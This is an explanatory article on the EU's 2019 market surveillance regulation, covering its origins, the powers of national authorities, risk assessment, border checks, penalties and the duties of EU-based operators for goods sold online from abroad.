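# Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance: origins, structure and enforcement powers

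## What is market surveillance, and why did the EU rewrite its rules in 2019?

Market surveillance means checking whether products on sale comply with the law and acting against those that do not. In the European Union (EU), national authorities do this under common rules because the 27 Member States share one market for goods. A kettle lawfully on sale in Portugal can normally be sold in Finland without a further check, and so can a dangerous kettle that no authority has caught. Most of the common rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), or "the 2019 regulation". It has applied in full since July 2021 to non-food products ranging from toys and machinery to lifts, fireworks and medical devices. It sets the minimum powers of national authorities, places duties on businesses and governs checks on goods that arrive from outside the EU.

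### How a product reaches the market

The requirements for products come from other laws, known collectively as Union harmonisation legislation. Each sets common EU requirements for a type of product, such as toys, machinery or radio equipment. Many of these laws set essential requirements, which describe a result (a machine must not injure its operator), and leave the technical detail to standards written by European standardisation bodies. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, the product is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

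Before selling the product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, which involves analysing the product's risks, testing it and compiling technical documentation that shows how it meets the requirements. The manufacturer does this alone for many products, but for riskier ones, such as gas boilers or masks that filter hazardous substances, the law also requires an independent conformity assessment body to examine the product or how the factory makes it. The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity, formally accepting responsibility, and affixes the CE marking, which appears on most chargers and toys.

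The CE marking is therefore the manufacturer's own statement. In most cases no public authority has seen the product by the time it goes on sale, although shoppers may take the marking for an official seal of approval. New car models, however, need approval from a public authority first, and some product laws, such as those on cosmetics and textile labels, do not use the CE marking.

This system is quick and fairly cheap for honest manufacturers, but a careless or dishonest one can put the CE marking on an untested charger, and nothing about the marking will show that the charger is untested. Examination by an outside body reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a factory can change a component afterwards and a trader can forge a certificate. In most cases, a public authority first checks whether a product complies with the law when the product is already on the market or is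 crossing the EU's border.

Those checks need someone to answer for the product, so the law sorts businesses by what they do. Making a product available on the market means supplying it for distribution, consumption or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. Placing on the market is the first time this happens. Under Article 3 of the 2019 regulation:

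- a manufacturer makes a product, or has someone else design or make it, and markets it under its own name or trademark;
- an importer is established in the EU and places a product from a non-EU country on the EU market;
- a distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the product available.

A supermarket that orders kettles from a factory in China and sells them under its own brand is legally the manufacturer, even though the factory makes them. If it brings in kettles under the factory's brand instead, it is the importer. A corner shop that buys a few of them for resale is a distributor. The recitals, the numbered reasons that open an EU law, place ultimate responsibility for compliance on the manufacturer.

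### From import checks to the 2008 package

Common rules on enforcement came later than common rules on products, and the first ones applied at the border. In February 1993, a few weeks after the single market opened, the Member States adopted Regulation 339/93 on safety checks for imported products. Routine customs checks between Member States had just ended, so a dangerous import that cleared one port could reach every country. The regulation required customs officers to hold goods that looked dangerous or lacked the required documents or markings, and to alert the national authority responsible for product safety. It did not cover goods already inside the market.

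The EU adopted a broader system, the New Legislative Framework, in 2008. *European product act*, Ashton's 2026 briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the framework's two central acts, Regulation 765/2008 and Decision 768/2008, both adopted on the same day. A companion regulation covered mutual recognition, the principle that goods without common EU requirements may circulate if they are lawfully on sale in one Member State.

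Regulation 765/2008 covered four subjects. It set rules for accreditation, by which a national body confirms that a laboratory or conformity assessment body is competent. Ashton stresses that accreditation is a public function and not a commercial activity. The regulation also laid down the general principles of the CE marking and created the first EU-wide framework for market surveillance, in force from January 2010. Finally, it repealed Regulation 339/93 and took over its border controls.

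Decision 768/2008 is a template for lawmakers. It contains model provisions on the duties of manufacturers, importers and distributors, the procedures for conformity assessment, and the bodies that carry it out. The EU copies these provisions into each new or revised product law, and they bind businesses only through those laws. This is why the duties of toy importers and pressure vessel importers are worded so similarly.

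### What the Commission found in 2017

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had doubts about the 2008 rules within a few years. In February 2013 it proposed a single market surveillance law for all non-food products. This would have merged the relevant parts of Regulation 765/2008, the General Product Safety Directive (the general law on consumer products) and many sector laws. Parliament adopted its position in April 2014, but the negotiations stalled in 2015.

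The Commission then evaluated how the market surveillance rules of Regulation 765/2008 had worked between 2010 and 2015. Its *Executive Summary of the REFIT Evaluation* (2017) called them "only partly effective". Cooperation between countries had grown a good deal, but not enough, and several of the groups where national authorities discuss a product sector lacked active participation. Countries differed widely in how they organised surveillance and in the staff, money and powers they gave it. Average annual budgets were unrelated to the size of the national market. The definitions were also out of date, especially for online sales.

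The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), published that December as part of a set of measures called the Goods Package, describes weak cooperation between national authorities. They made too little use of two shared systems, RAPEX, the rapid alert system for dangerous products (now called Safety Gate), and ICSMS, a database of findings about products. When an authority in one country reported that it had acted against a product, its counterparts elsewhere rarely restricted sales themselves. Customs and market surveillance authorities had little scope to use test reports from other countries, so they risked testing the same product twice. Online sales added to these problems because an authority has no jurisdiction over a seller outside its own territory.

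The Commission argued for a new EU law mainly because of these differences between countries. If one country checks less strictly than its neighbours, importers can bring their goods in there, and the goods can then move freely to the other Member States. The Commission chose a regulation, which applies directly in every Member State, because it believed that a directive, which each state must first write into national law, would leave the jurisdictional boundaries in place.

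This reasoning is stronger for some of the faults than for others. A law can give authorities inspection powers they lack, but it seems less able to make officials use a database they already had but neglected, or to fund more inspectors. The 2019 regulation does require Member States to give their authorities sufficient budgets and staff, but it sets no figures for either.

Evidence on the state of the market was thin. The European Commission wrote that the available data suggested non-compliant products were still reaching the market and were "possibly increasing". The executive summary gives no rate of non-compliance and warns that poor data in the national reports limited the cost analysis.

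Even a precise rate from national inspections would need careful interpretation, because inspectors do not pick products at random. They target products they suspect are unsafe, as the 2019 regulation now requires. Under Article 11, authorities must consider known hazards, a company's past record and consumer complaints, among other things, when they decide what to check. Suppose 10,000 models of charger are on sale and 1,000 of them, or 10%, are unsafe. An authority follows up complaints, tests 100 suspicious models and finds that 60 are unsafe. The 60% rate is correct for the sample but six times the rate in the market. If better intelligence raises the figure to 70% the next year, the market may not have changed. Only a random sample would support an estimate for the whole market, but testing one would use scarce laboratory time mostly on safe chargers.

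### What changed in 2019

Parliament and the Council adopted the 2019 regulation on 20 June 2019. It is narrower than the law the Commission proposed in 2013, because the general rules on consumer product safety stayed in a separate act. In 2017, the Commission proposed that Articles 15 to 29 of Regulation 765/2008, which covered market surveillance and border controls, should stop applying only to a list of product laws. The final text went further, deleting those articles and replacing them with new rules. References to the deleted articles in older product laws still work because Article 39 of the 2019 regulation redirects them to the new provisions.

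The rest of Regulation 765/2008 remains in force, including its rules on accreditation and its principles on the CE marking. The two regulations still depend on each other. When a business presents a test report or certificate from an accredited conformity assessment body, a market surveillance authority must take due account of it.

The main additions were these:

| Subject | Before, under Regulation 765/2008 | Since, under the 2019 regulation |
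|---|---|---|
| Powers of authorities | A general duty on states to grant the necessary powers, which varied widely in practice | A minimum list of powers that every state must grant |
| Responsible business in the EU | No general requirement | Required for certain product types, such as toys and electrical equipment |
| Fulfilment service providers (firms that store, pack or dispatch goods for other sellers) | Not among the economic operators, the businesses with legal duties for a product | Economic operators, against whom authorities can act |
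| Findings from another state | No general presumption | A product found non-compliant in one state is presumed non-compliant in the others, unless an authority there reaches the opposite result through its own investigation |
| Coordination | Separate groups for each product sector | The EU Product Compliance Network, above the sector groups |

Each row addresses a complaint from 2017. Authorities had tended to ignore other countries' findings, so under the presumption an authority that disagrees with a colleague abroad now has to investigate for itself. The row on fulfilment service providers comes from experience with online trade. The EU noted in the recitals that these firms do many of the same things as importers but don't always meet the legal definition of one, which had left a gap in enforcement.

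### How the regulation is built

The Regulation has 44 articles in eleven chapters. Chapter I states the aim, scope and definitions. Chapter II covers businesses: the operator in the EU, the authorised representatives whom manufacturers may appoint, distance sales and the duty to cooperate with authorities. Chapter III covers help for businesses, such as free information on product rules. Chapter IV requires each Member State to designate its market surveillance authorities, appoint a single liaison office to represent the authorities' coordinated position, and draw up a national strategy at least every four years.

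Chapter V matters most to anyone under investigation. It sets out the authorities' powers, the measures they can order, the procedural rights of businesses and the rules on products that present a serious risk. Chapter VI obliges authorities to help one another across borders, and Chapter VII governs goods entering the EU. Chapter VIII covers the Network, the shared database and cooperation with non-EU countries. Chapters IX to XI deal with funding, amendments to three older laws, penalties, reviews and dates. Member states still set the penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

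### Which products it covers

The 2019 regulation applies only to products covered by the Union harmonisation legislation in its Annex I, which had 70 entries in 2019. The Italian version of the consolidated text of 12 August 2026, the European Union's *Regolamento (UE) 2019/1020 del Parlamento europeo e del Consiglio* (2019), lists 73 acts. That number slightly overstates the variety because some old laws are listed alongside their replacements, such as the 1994 packaging directive and the 2025 regulation that repeals it. The list does not cover food, animal feed, medicines, or living plants and animals.

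Each new product law sets out whether it joins the system. The European Union's *Article 66 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2024) adds the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements, to Annex I as point 72. The August 2026 text of the regulation does not yet include that point. The AI Act applies the regulation to AI systems.

Where a sector law has a more specific provision with the same objective, that provision applies instead of the corresponding part of the 2019 regulation for products on the list. The recitals give the laws on cosmetics, medical devices and motor vehicles as examples. The rest of the regulation still applies to these products, so an authority must check before each step whether the sector law already regulates it. This preserves arrangements that suit a particular industry but makes the applicable rule harder to find.

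The border rules in Articles 25 to 28 apply more widely than the rest of the regulation. They cover all products subject to EU law, whether or not they are on the list, unless another EU law has specific provisions on organising import controls. For example, customs can hold a bookcase at the border under the 2019 regulation, even though bookcases have no harmonisation law of their own and fall under the general rules on consumer product safety. According to the recitals, this wider scope was needed because the old border articles had also covered all products, and deleting them without an equally broad replacement would have left a gap in border controls.

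The rules took effect in two stages. The articles on the Network, the sector groups, the Commission's tasks and the financing of activities applied from 1 January 2021. Everything else, including the new powers and the requirement for an operator in the EU, applied from 16 July 2021. Member States then had until 16 October 2021 to notify the Commission of their penalties, and until 16 July 2022 to draw up their first national strategies.

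## What can an authority do when it suspects a product breaks the rules?

Authorities cannot test every product on sale, so they first decide which ones to check. Article 11(3) requires them to base that decision on risk. They must consider known hazards, past breaches, complaints, media reports, the operations under a company's control, and the risk profiles that customs officers draw up for imports. An authority can also open an investigation on its own initiative.

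Authorities check documents and, where appropriate, carry out physical and laboratory tests. In the recitals, the European Union acknowledges that checks burden businesses and asks authorities to do only what effective control requires. It also accepts that paperwork often cannot replace a test. If authorities keep finding serious breaches in a product category, the Commission may set how often authorities throughout the EU must check it and how many samples they must take.

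### Collecting evidence

Article 14(4) lists the minimum powers that every Member State must give its authorities. An inspector can use these powers only once national law grants them. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung der Marktüberwachung*, the bill for Germany's Market Surveillance Act, is based on the distinction between the EU's surveillance rules, which apply directly, and these powers, which each state must confer itself.

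An authority can require a business to hand over documents, technical specifications and data about a product's compliance, in any format and wherever the business keeps them. This includes access to embedded software, the code that runs inside the product, as far as the authority needs it to judge compliance. The authority can also require the business to disclose its supply chain, the number of units on the market and any other models with the same technical characteristics. Information about other models is useful because one factory may sell the same circuit board in several differently branded cases. The authority can also demand information that helps to establish who owns a website.

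Inspectors may arrive unannounced and may enter any premises, land or vehicle that a business uses for its trade. This seems broad enough to cover a home garage where an online seller keeps stock. Under recital 39, inspectors should also be able to question staff on site and record the answers, although Article 14(4) does not list this separately.

Authorities can also acquire samples and reverse-engineer them, taking a product apart to work out how it was made. They may buy the samples under a cover identity, which keeps a trader from recognising the buyer as an inspector and sending a specially chosen unit.

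Article 14(4) sets no special condition on covert buying, whereas recital 40 reserves it for cases where authorities cannot get the evidence by other means. Recitals help to interpret an EU law but do not bind as its articles do, so a trader who objected to a covert purchase would probably do better to argue that it was disproportionate than to rely on recital 40. Later legislation treats the practice as fairly routine. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the general law on consumer product safety, requires the Commission to regularly organise joint inspections of products that authorities have bought under a cover identity. That duty does not extend to products covered by Union harmonisation legislation.

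### Stopping the breach

Once it has evidence, an authority can require the business to end the non-compliance or remove the risk. If the business does not act, or the problem persists, the authority can restrict or ban sales. It can also order a withdrawal, which stops products in the supply chain from going any further, or a recall, which gets back products that end users already have. Authorities must also have the power to impose penalties.

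Article 14(4) restricts the powers over online content more tightly, allowing an authority to use them only when it has no other effective way to eliminate a serious risk. The authority must first require the removal of content that refers to the product, or an explicit warning to users. If that fails, it can require providers of online services to restrict access to the site or app. The 2019 regulation defines an online interface as one that a business runs, or has run for it, to give end users access to its own products, so the power is aimed at sellers' own sites. Online marketplaces have separate duties. Recital 41 is again stricter than the article, referring to a risk of "serious and irreparable harm".

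### Limits on the powers

Under Article 14(2), authorities must use these powers in proportion to the nature of the breach and the harm it causes or could cause. An unannounced warehouse search would be hard to justify if the only fault was a missing postal address. Authorities must also respect fundamental rights, data protection rules and the procedural safeguards in national law.

Article 14(3) lets each state decide whether its authorities exercise their powers directly, through another public body or by applying to a court. Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter business premises, inspectors must get it first. Authorities with the same minimum powers may therefore be able to inspect premises the same morning in one country but have to apply to a court first in another.

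Austria divides the work between authorities in some sectors. According to the legal database JUSLINE, the federal metrology office carries out market surveillance for certain products under the country's unfair competition law, but the district authority imposes the fines, acting as the "other authority" that Article 14(3) allows. JUSLINE's *§ 53 MEG 2. Marktüberwachung*, a provision of Austria's metrology act, allows authorities to take almost all the measures in Article 14(4), but omits penalties and the blocking of online interfaces. The state may have given those two powers to another body.

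### From finding to recall

Authorities can act under Article 16 if a product does not conform to the law, or if it is liable to endanger users when they use it as intended or in a foreseeable way. They can therefore act against a charger that meets every written requirement but still gives shocks.

After such a finding, the authority must without delay require the business to take corrective action within a set period. The action must be proportionate and can range from correcting a label to withdrawing, recalling or destroying the product. The authority may accept warnings alone as the remedy only where the product presents a risk in certain conditions or to certain users, such as small children.

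Under Article 18, an authority must give the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order, and tell the business how it can challenge it and by when. Before acting, the authority must give the business at least 10 working days to be heard. The phrase "measure, decision or order" is wide enough to cover the initial demand for corrective action as well as a later ban. If the matter is too urgent to wait, for example because people could be hurt, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the business as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

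If the business still does not take the required action, or the risk remains, the authority must ensure that the product is withdrawn or recalled, or that its sale is banned or restricted. It must also inform the public, the Commission and the other Member States.

Recalls of consumer products follow the 2023 regulation. The business must directly contact every affected customer it can identify, using the customer data it holds. A written notice must carry the headline "Product safety recall" and tell people to stop using the product immediately. It must not play down the danger with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or state that nobody has reported an accident. Consumers can normally choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. A refund must at least equal the price they paid, and they do not pay for return shipping.

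### How authorities judge a serious risk

A risk is serious if the likelihood and severity of the harm together call for rapid intervention. Authorities must then ban sales of the product, or have it withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would eliminate the risk. They cannot classify a risk as serious just because a safer competing product exists.

The detailed method is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024). An assessor describes the shortest path from the defect to the injury in no more than five steps, estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the probabilities. The assessor then grades the injury. A minor injury needs only first aid, and a moderate one may need a hospital visit but heals within about six months. A severe injury normally means a hospital stay and lasting effects. The life-threatening grade covers possible death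 and disability of more than about 10%. The two results meet in this grid:

| Probability during the product's lifetime | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Life-threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
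| Over 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| Over 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Over 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Suppose the insulation fails in 1 charger in 20, 1 user in 10 then touches a live part, and 1 such shock in 25 is fatal. The probability of a death is 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/25, or 1 in 5,000, which makes the risk serious. If a second assessor halves each of the three estimates, the probability falls to 1 in 40,000 and the risk drops from serious to high. Good accident data would narrow the disagreement, but there may be none for a new product.

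For some well-known dangers, the European Commission presumes a serious risk, so an authority can send an alert about a product without an individual risk assessment. Examples include small parts that come off toys for children under three, and electrical products with defective components that can cause a shock or fire. However, Article 19 of the 2019 regulation still requires an appropriate risk assessment to decide that a risk is serious, so a business could challenge an authority that relied on the presumption alone.

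### The Safety Gate alert

An authority that acts against a serious risk must alert the rest of the EU through Safety Gate if the reasons for the measure, or its effects, reach beyond its own country. It must also report any voluntary measures a business takes if the product has already been on the market. According to the Safety Gate report for 2025, the system links authorities in 30 countries, and its use became compulsory in 2002.

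Articles 25 and 26 of the 2023 regulation now govern the alerts, including those about products covered by harmonised rules. Article 20 of the 2019 regulation still refers to RAPEX, the system's former name, and to the 2001 directive that created it. The 2023 regulation repealed that directive from 13 December 2024 and redirected the old references to its own provisions.

The authority must send the alert without delay, and within four working days of the measure. The alert identifies the product, with photographs and any batch number available, and describes the risk, the measure and the supply chain. The Commission then has four working days from receiving a complete alert to check it and, if it meets the requirements, pass it to the other states. It also publishes selected details on a website where shoppers can look up a product.

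### Stopping goods at the border

It is easier to stop a container than to trace its contents to thousands of homes. Goods from outside the EU enter its market through a customs procedure called release for free circulation. Customs officers, or another body that the state designates, select goods for checks on the basis of risk. Under Article 26, they must suspend the release if:

- required documents are missing or look false, inaccurate or incomplete;
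- required markings or labels are missing;
- the CE marking or another required marking is false or misleading;
- the goods need a responsible business in the EU, but its name and contact details are missing;
- there is any other reason to believe that the product breaks EU law or presents a serious risk.

When customs suspends the release of goods, it must immediately notify the market surveillance authority, which can also request a suspension itself. The authority then has four working days to ask customs to keep holding the goods. If it makes no request, customs must release them once all other formalities are complete. Four days will often be too short for a laboratory test, so the authority may have to decide from documents and a quick inspection. Article 27 sets no maximum period for an extended suspension, although the authority must still act proportionately.

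Release by customs does not prove that a product complies with the law. Customs may not have checked the product at all, or may have checked only its documents. An importer therefore cannot defend an unsafe charger by pointing out that it cleared customs.

If the authority concludes that the goods present a serious risk, it bans them from the market and tells customs to refuse release. Customs then enters a notice in its data system that begins "Dangerous product". If the goods break the rules but don't present a serious risk, the notice begins "Product not in conformity". If the importer later declares the goods for another customs procedure, and the authority does not object, the notice goes with them. Customs may also destroy goods that endanger health and safety if this is necessary and proportionate, at the expense of whoever declared them.

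### An invented example: the phone charger

The following case is invented. An importer sells a phone charger through its own web shop, and a second shipment is on its way.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Articles of the 2019 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 September | After four complaints about overheating, an inspector buys five chargers under a cover identity. | 11(3), 14(4)(j) |
| Monday 21 September | The laboratory finds a defective component that could let mains voltage reach the phone cable. | 16(1) |
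| Tuesday 22 September | The authority bans sales and demands a recall by Friday. Because of the danger, it does not hear the importer first. It also requests sales figures and gives customs the model number. | 14(4)(b), 16(2), 18(3), 19, 25(5) |
| Wednesday 23 September | Customs officers find 3,000 of the chargers in a container, suspend their release and notify the authority. | 26 |
| Thursday 24 September | The authority sends a Safety Gate alert and asks customs to keep holding the container. | 20, 27 |
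| Friday 25 September | The importer has stopped sales but refuses to recall the 4,000 chargers it has already sold, because nobody has been hurt. | 16(5) |
| Monday 28 September | The authority hears the importer, who presents an accredited laboratory's test report. The report covers an older version with a different component, so the authority upholds its decision. | 11(5), 18(3) |
| Tuesday 29 September | The authority orders the recall, bans the chargers in the container from the market and tells customs to refuse their release. | 16(5), 19, 28(1) |

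The authority met both four-day limits. The alert was due by Monday 28 September. Without the request to customs, the container could have left the port after Tuesday 29 September. The importer has its customers' email addresses from the web shop, so it must write to them directly.

The case would have moved more slowly if the only fault had been a missing address on the packaging. If the authority had told the importer on 22 September what it intended to order, the importer would have had until at least 6 October to respond, and new labels might have solved the problem.

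### Who pays, and how large the fines are

Article 15 allows a Member State to let its authorities reclaim all their costs from the business responsible when a product does not comply. These can include the costs of testing, storage and refusing goods at the border. In the invented case, the authority could bill the importer for the laboratory test and for storing the container, but only if national law provides for it. When a product turns out to comply, the public pays for the test, so an authority with a small budget takes a financial risk each time it orders an expensive test.

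Under Article 41, each state must set penalties for breaches of the 2019 regulation and of the product laws listed in its Annex II. In recital 65, the European Union identifies differences between national sanctions as one of the main reasons for weak deterrence, but leaves the amounts to the states.

The maximum fine for breaking construction product rules is €50,000 in both Germany and the Austrian state of Styria. Under Germany's Construction Products Act (text on gesetze.legal), that maximum applies to the more serious breaches, such as storing a product in a way that affects its conformity, and the maximum for other breaches is €10,000. Under Styria's law (text on JUSLINE), an offender may go to prison for up to six weeks if the authorities cannot collect the fine. Money from fines for the first eight offences on the Styrian law's list goes to the Austrian Institute of Construction Engineering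 to pay for market surveillance.

The gap within Austria is much wider. The unfair competition law caps fines for breaches involving three of the product laws in Annex I at €2,900, according to JUSLINE. A trader who makes €1 on each of 5,000 non-compliant items would earn more than that, although having to withdraw the items or pay for testing could still wipe out the profit.

Germany's Market Surveillance Act allows courts to impose up to a year in prison for certain intentional breaches if the offender has persistently repeated the breach or has endangered someone's life, health or valuable property (lexmea, *§ 22 MüG*).

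## Who answers for products sold online from outside the EU?

The importer in the charger case had an office, a stock of chargers and a list of customers, all of which inspectors could examine. If a seller in Shenzhen posts the same charger straight to a buyer in Madrid, there may be no business in the EU to inspect. The Spanish authority can buy the charger, test it and find that it gives shocks, but it cannot search a warehouse in China and is unlikely to collect a fine there.

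The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2025) states that 2.3 billion items worth up to €150 each entered the EU in 2023, compared with about 300 million conventional commercial imports a year. In Toy Industries of Europe's *Joint letter on EPA and platforms* (2026), industry groups complain that without a responsible business in the EU, the EU's requirements "effectively become optional for overseas sellers".

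### When an online offer counts as an EU sale

Under Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a product offered online or through another form of distance selling counts as available on the EU market if the offer targets end users in the EU. An offer does so if the business directs its activities to a Member State "by any means". A seller abroad therefore cannot rely on the argument that it sells in China and that the buyer does the importing. Because the offer is enough, an authority can act before anyone has bought the product.

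Authorities judge case by case whether an online offer targets buyers in the EU. The regulation's recitals list relevant factors, such as where the seller can deliver, which languages the site offers and how customers can pay. Being able to open the website from the EU is not enough. A shop in Shenzhen that has a Polish-language site, accepts złoty and delivers to Warsaw is clearly targeting Poland, while one that delivers only within China is not. An English-language shop that charges in dollars and ships worldwide is harder to classify, and the recitals do not rank the factors.

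### The operator in the EU

For certain products, Article 4 adds a condition: nobody may place the product on the market unless an economic operator established in the EU is responsible for a set of tasks. Four kinds of business can be this Article 4 operator:

- the manufacturer, if it is established in the EU;
- the importer, if the manufacturer is not;
- an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU with a written mandate from the manufacturer to perform the tasks;
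- a fulfilment service provider in the EU, for the products it handles, if none of the other three is in the EU.

A fulfilment service provider offers at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching for goods it does not own. The definition excludes postal, parcel delivery and freight services, so a courier does not become responsible for a product by carrying it.

Where the product law requires a declaration of conformity and technical documentation, the operator must verify that they exist, keep the declaration available for authorities and ensure that authorities can get the technical documentation on request. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the operator must supply everything needed to show that the product complies, in a language the authority can easily understand. It must also tell the authorities when it has reason to believe that a product presents a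 risk. If the product does not comply, the operator must make sure that someone corrects the problem immediately or, if that is impossible, reduces the risk.

The operator's name or trade mark and its contact details, including a postal address, must appear on the product, its packaging, the parcel or an accompanying document. The 2019 regulation does not require them in the online offer, so under that regulation alone, neither a shopper nor an inspector could count on seeing them before the parcel arrived.

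### Which products need an operator

Article 4 covers only some of the products in Annex I. The original text named 18 product laws, and later amendments added batteries and critical raw materials. The consolidated text of 23 May 2024 therefore lists 20 laws, on these subjects:

- toys, gas appliances, personal protective equipment, recreational craft, and fireworks and other pyrotechnic articles;
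- low-voltage electrical equipment, radio equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, hazardous substances in electronics, ecodesign and batteries;
- machinery, noise from outdoor equipment, pressure equipment, simple pressure vessels, and equipment for explosive atmospheres;
- construction products, measuring instruments, non-automatic weighing instruments and critical raw materials.

Other laws can apply Article 4 without being on this list, as the 2019 rules on drones do.

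The Commission's 2017 proposal was much wider. It covered every harmonised product in the annex except cosmetics, medical devices and energy-related products, whose own laws already required a responsible person in the EU. Parliament and the Council limited the rule to areas where they saw a need for a contact point. They also left out products whose own laws already had much the same effect, such as detergents, cars and civil explosives, and left out lifts, cableways and transportable pressure equipment, where they considered that risks were low or most trade went through traditional channels.

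The shorter list makes border checks harder because officers must first establish whether Article 4 applies. Customs authorities told the Commission's consultants that extending the article to all harmonised products would simplify their controls.

### One toy, three routes

Suppose a company in Vietnam makes a wooden toy train, and a family in Spain orders one online. Article 4 covers toys.

| How the train reaches Spain | Article 4 operator | Is an authorised representative needed? |
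|---|---|---|
| A Dutch company imports the trains and sells them through its web shop. | The Dutch importer | No |
| The Vietnamese maker sells online and keeps stock in Poland, where a fulfilment service provider stores, packs and dispatches it. | The fulfilment service provider, if the maker has no representative in the EU | No, but the maker can appoint one to take over the tasks |
| The maker posts each train from Vietnam to the buyer. | The authorised representative | Yes |

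The Polish warehouse firm may never have seen the train's technical documentation, but it must be able to get those documents for an authority. A cautious firm would ask for the name of an authorised representative before accepting the stock.

When the train is sent directly to the family, only a representative appointed by the manufacturer can fill the role. The family is an end user, not an importer, and the definition of a fulfilment service provider excludes the courier. Without a representative, the sale is unlawful even if the train is safe, and customs can stop the parcel. A trader in Hanoi who resells the trains cannot appoint a representative itself, because the mandate must come from the manufacturer.

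The manufacturer, not its representative, keeps ultimate responsibility for the train's safety and compliance. If the paint contains too much lead, the representative must hand over the documents and see that corrective action follows, but Article 4 does not require it to have tested the paint. A representative that ignores an authority breaches its own duties. Article 5 requires it to have the means to do its job and to show the authority its mandate on request.

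The Dutch importer has more duties, because toy law gives importers duties of their own and Article 4 leaves those in place. A manufacturer who sells directly can therefore meet Article 4 through someone with narrower duties than an importer's. In its statement *EU must step up its efforts*, the European consumer federation BEUC says the concept of the authorised representative "does not work" in practice, because it remains difficult to identify who is responsible and make them follow the rules.

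### Where online marketplaces fit in

Many products sold online from outside the EU are sold through an online marketplace, a service through which other traders sell to consumers. A marketplace that only hosts traders' offers is not an economic operator under the 2019 regulation, because it stores content it does not control and neither makes nor supplies the products. It therefore cannot be the Article 4 operator, so there may be nobody in the EU who is responsible for a product ordered through a well-known marketplace.

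Article 7(2) requires online services, including marketplaces, to help an authority, when asked in a specific case, act against the risks of a product that a trader offers or has offered through them. An authority could, for example, ask a marketplace to identify a seller. The duty does not require a marketplace to search all its listings for illegal goods.

A marketplace takes on more responsibility when it does more than host listings. If it stores and packs other traders' trains in the EU, it is a fulfilment service provider for those trains. If its EU company buys trains in Vietnam and sells them itself, it is the importer, and if it sells them under its own brand, it is the manufacturer. A company can have different roles for different products, so an inspector has to establish how the particular train reached the buyer.

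### What later laws added

Since 13 December 2024, Article 16 of the 2023 regulation on consumer product safety has required a responsible person in the EU for consumer products that have no harmonised rules, such as bookcases. The same four kinds of business can fill this role, but they must also regularly check the product against its technical documentation, which brings them closer to judging its safety.

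The 2023 regulation also requires sellers to identify the responsible business in the online offer itself, for harmonised consumer products as well as others. Article 22 requires marketplaces to design their sites so that sellers can enter these details and shoppers can see them. Marketplaces must also register in the Safety Gate Portal and name a single point of contact. By the end of 2025, more than 1,200 had registered, according to the European Commission (2026).

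Article 22 also requires a marketplace to act without undue delay, and within two working days, when an authority orders it to remove an offer of a dangerous product, block access to it or display a warning. The marketplace has three working days to deal with a product safety notice from a customer or anyone else. Authorities can find such offers with the Commission's eSurveillance WebCrawler, which searches for products still on sale online despite a Safety Gate alert and generates removal requests.

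Under Article 30 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online intermediaries, a marketplace may let a trader sell to consumers only after the trader has supplied its name, contact details, identification, payment account and any trade register number. The trader must also certify that it will offer only products that comply with EU law. The marketplace must make its best efforts to assess whether the information is reliable and complete. These rules should make it harder to trade anonymously, but a trader's promise to comply does not show that its products do.

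The act keeps the older principle that a host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about. Once it knows, it loses that protection unless it quickly removes the content or blocks access to it. A marketplace is also not protected from claims under consumer protection law if it leads an average consumer to believe that it supplies the product itself. Marketplaces still have no general duty to monitor what traders post.

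### How often sellers comply with Article 4

The Commission had to report on Article 4 by 16 July 2023. It published the report on 3 March 2025, explaining that it would have had only one year of findings by the original date. The consultancy Deloitte did most of the research between August 2023 and July 2024, using surveys and 19 interviews. Of the EU's roughly 1,000 market surveillance authorities, 118 replied, including 25 from Germany. Ten customs authorities and 60 manufacturers also replied, but only two importers, one fulfilment service provider and no authorised representatives did. The evidence therefore covers inspectors' experience much better than that of the businesses Article 4 relies on.

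Compliance looked high in ordinary inspections. Authorities reported 29,745 checks on Article 4 in 2022. The operator's details were missing in 7% of cases, and in another 5% the named business was unreachable or denied responsibility.

A separate exercise between July and December 2023 produced a far worse result. Authorities from 11 Member States picked 215 online offers from businesses outside the EU and asked those businesses, usually the manufacturers, to name their Article 4 operator. Only 43% did. The authorities then contacted the operators named, and 34% of them confirmed the role. The Commission could consider 31 of the 215 offers (14%) compliant.

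This exercise concentrated on the sales that Article 4 was meant to address, whereas the ordinary inspections also covered shops and other channels. It also counted operators that did not reply as failures. A manufacturer that ignored a letter from a foreign authority may still have printed a valid address on the box, so the true rate could be higher than 14%, although an operator that never replies is little help to an inspector dealing with a dangerous toy.

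The Commission found no clear sign that Article 4 had made products safer. Half of the 108 authorities that dealt with the relevant products had noticed no change in compliance and safety, and another 37% had no opinion. Inspectors found breaches in 12% of their checks on Article 4 products in both 2019 and 2022. Because the inspections were targeted, these rates might not reflect a change in the wider market.

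Having a contact seems to help once an authority finds one. When authorities approached operators about a suspected breach, 72% always or usually got a reply. Authorities found it much harder to find a fulfilment service provider whose name was not on the product, and extra effort usually did not help. They also had trouble interpreting "addressing" and "dispatching", two of the services that define such a provider.

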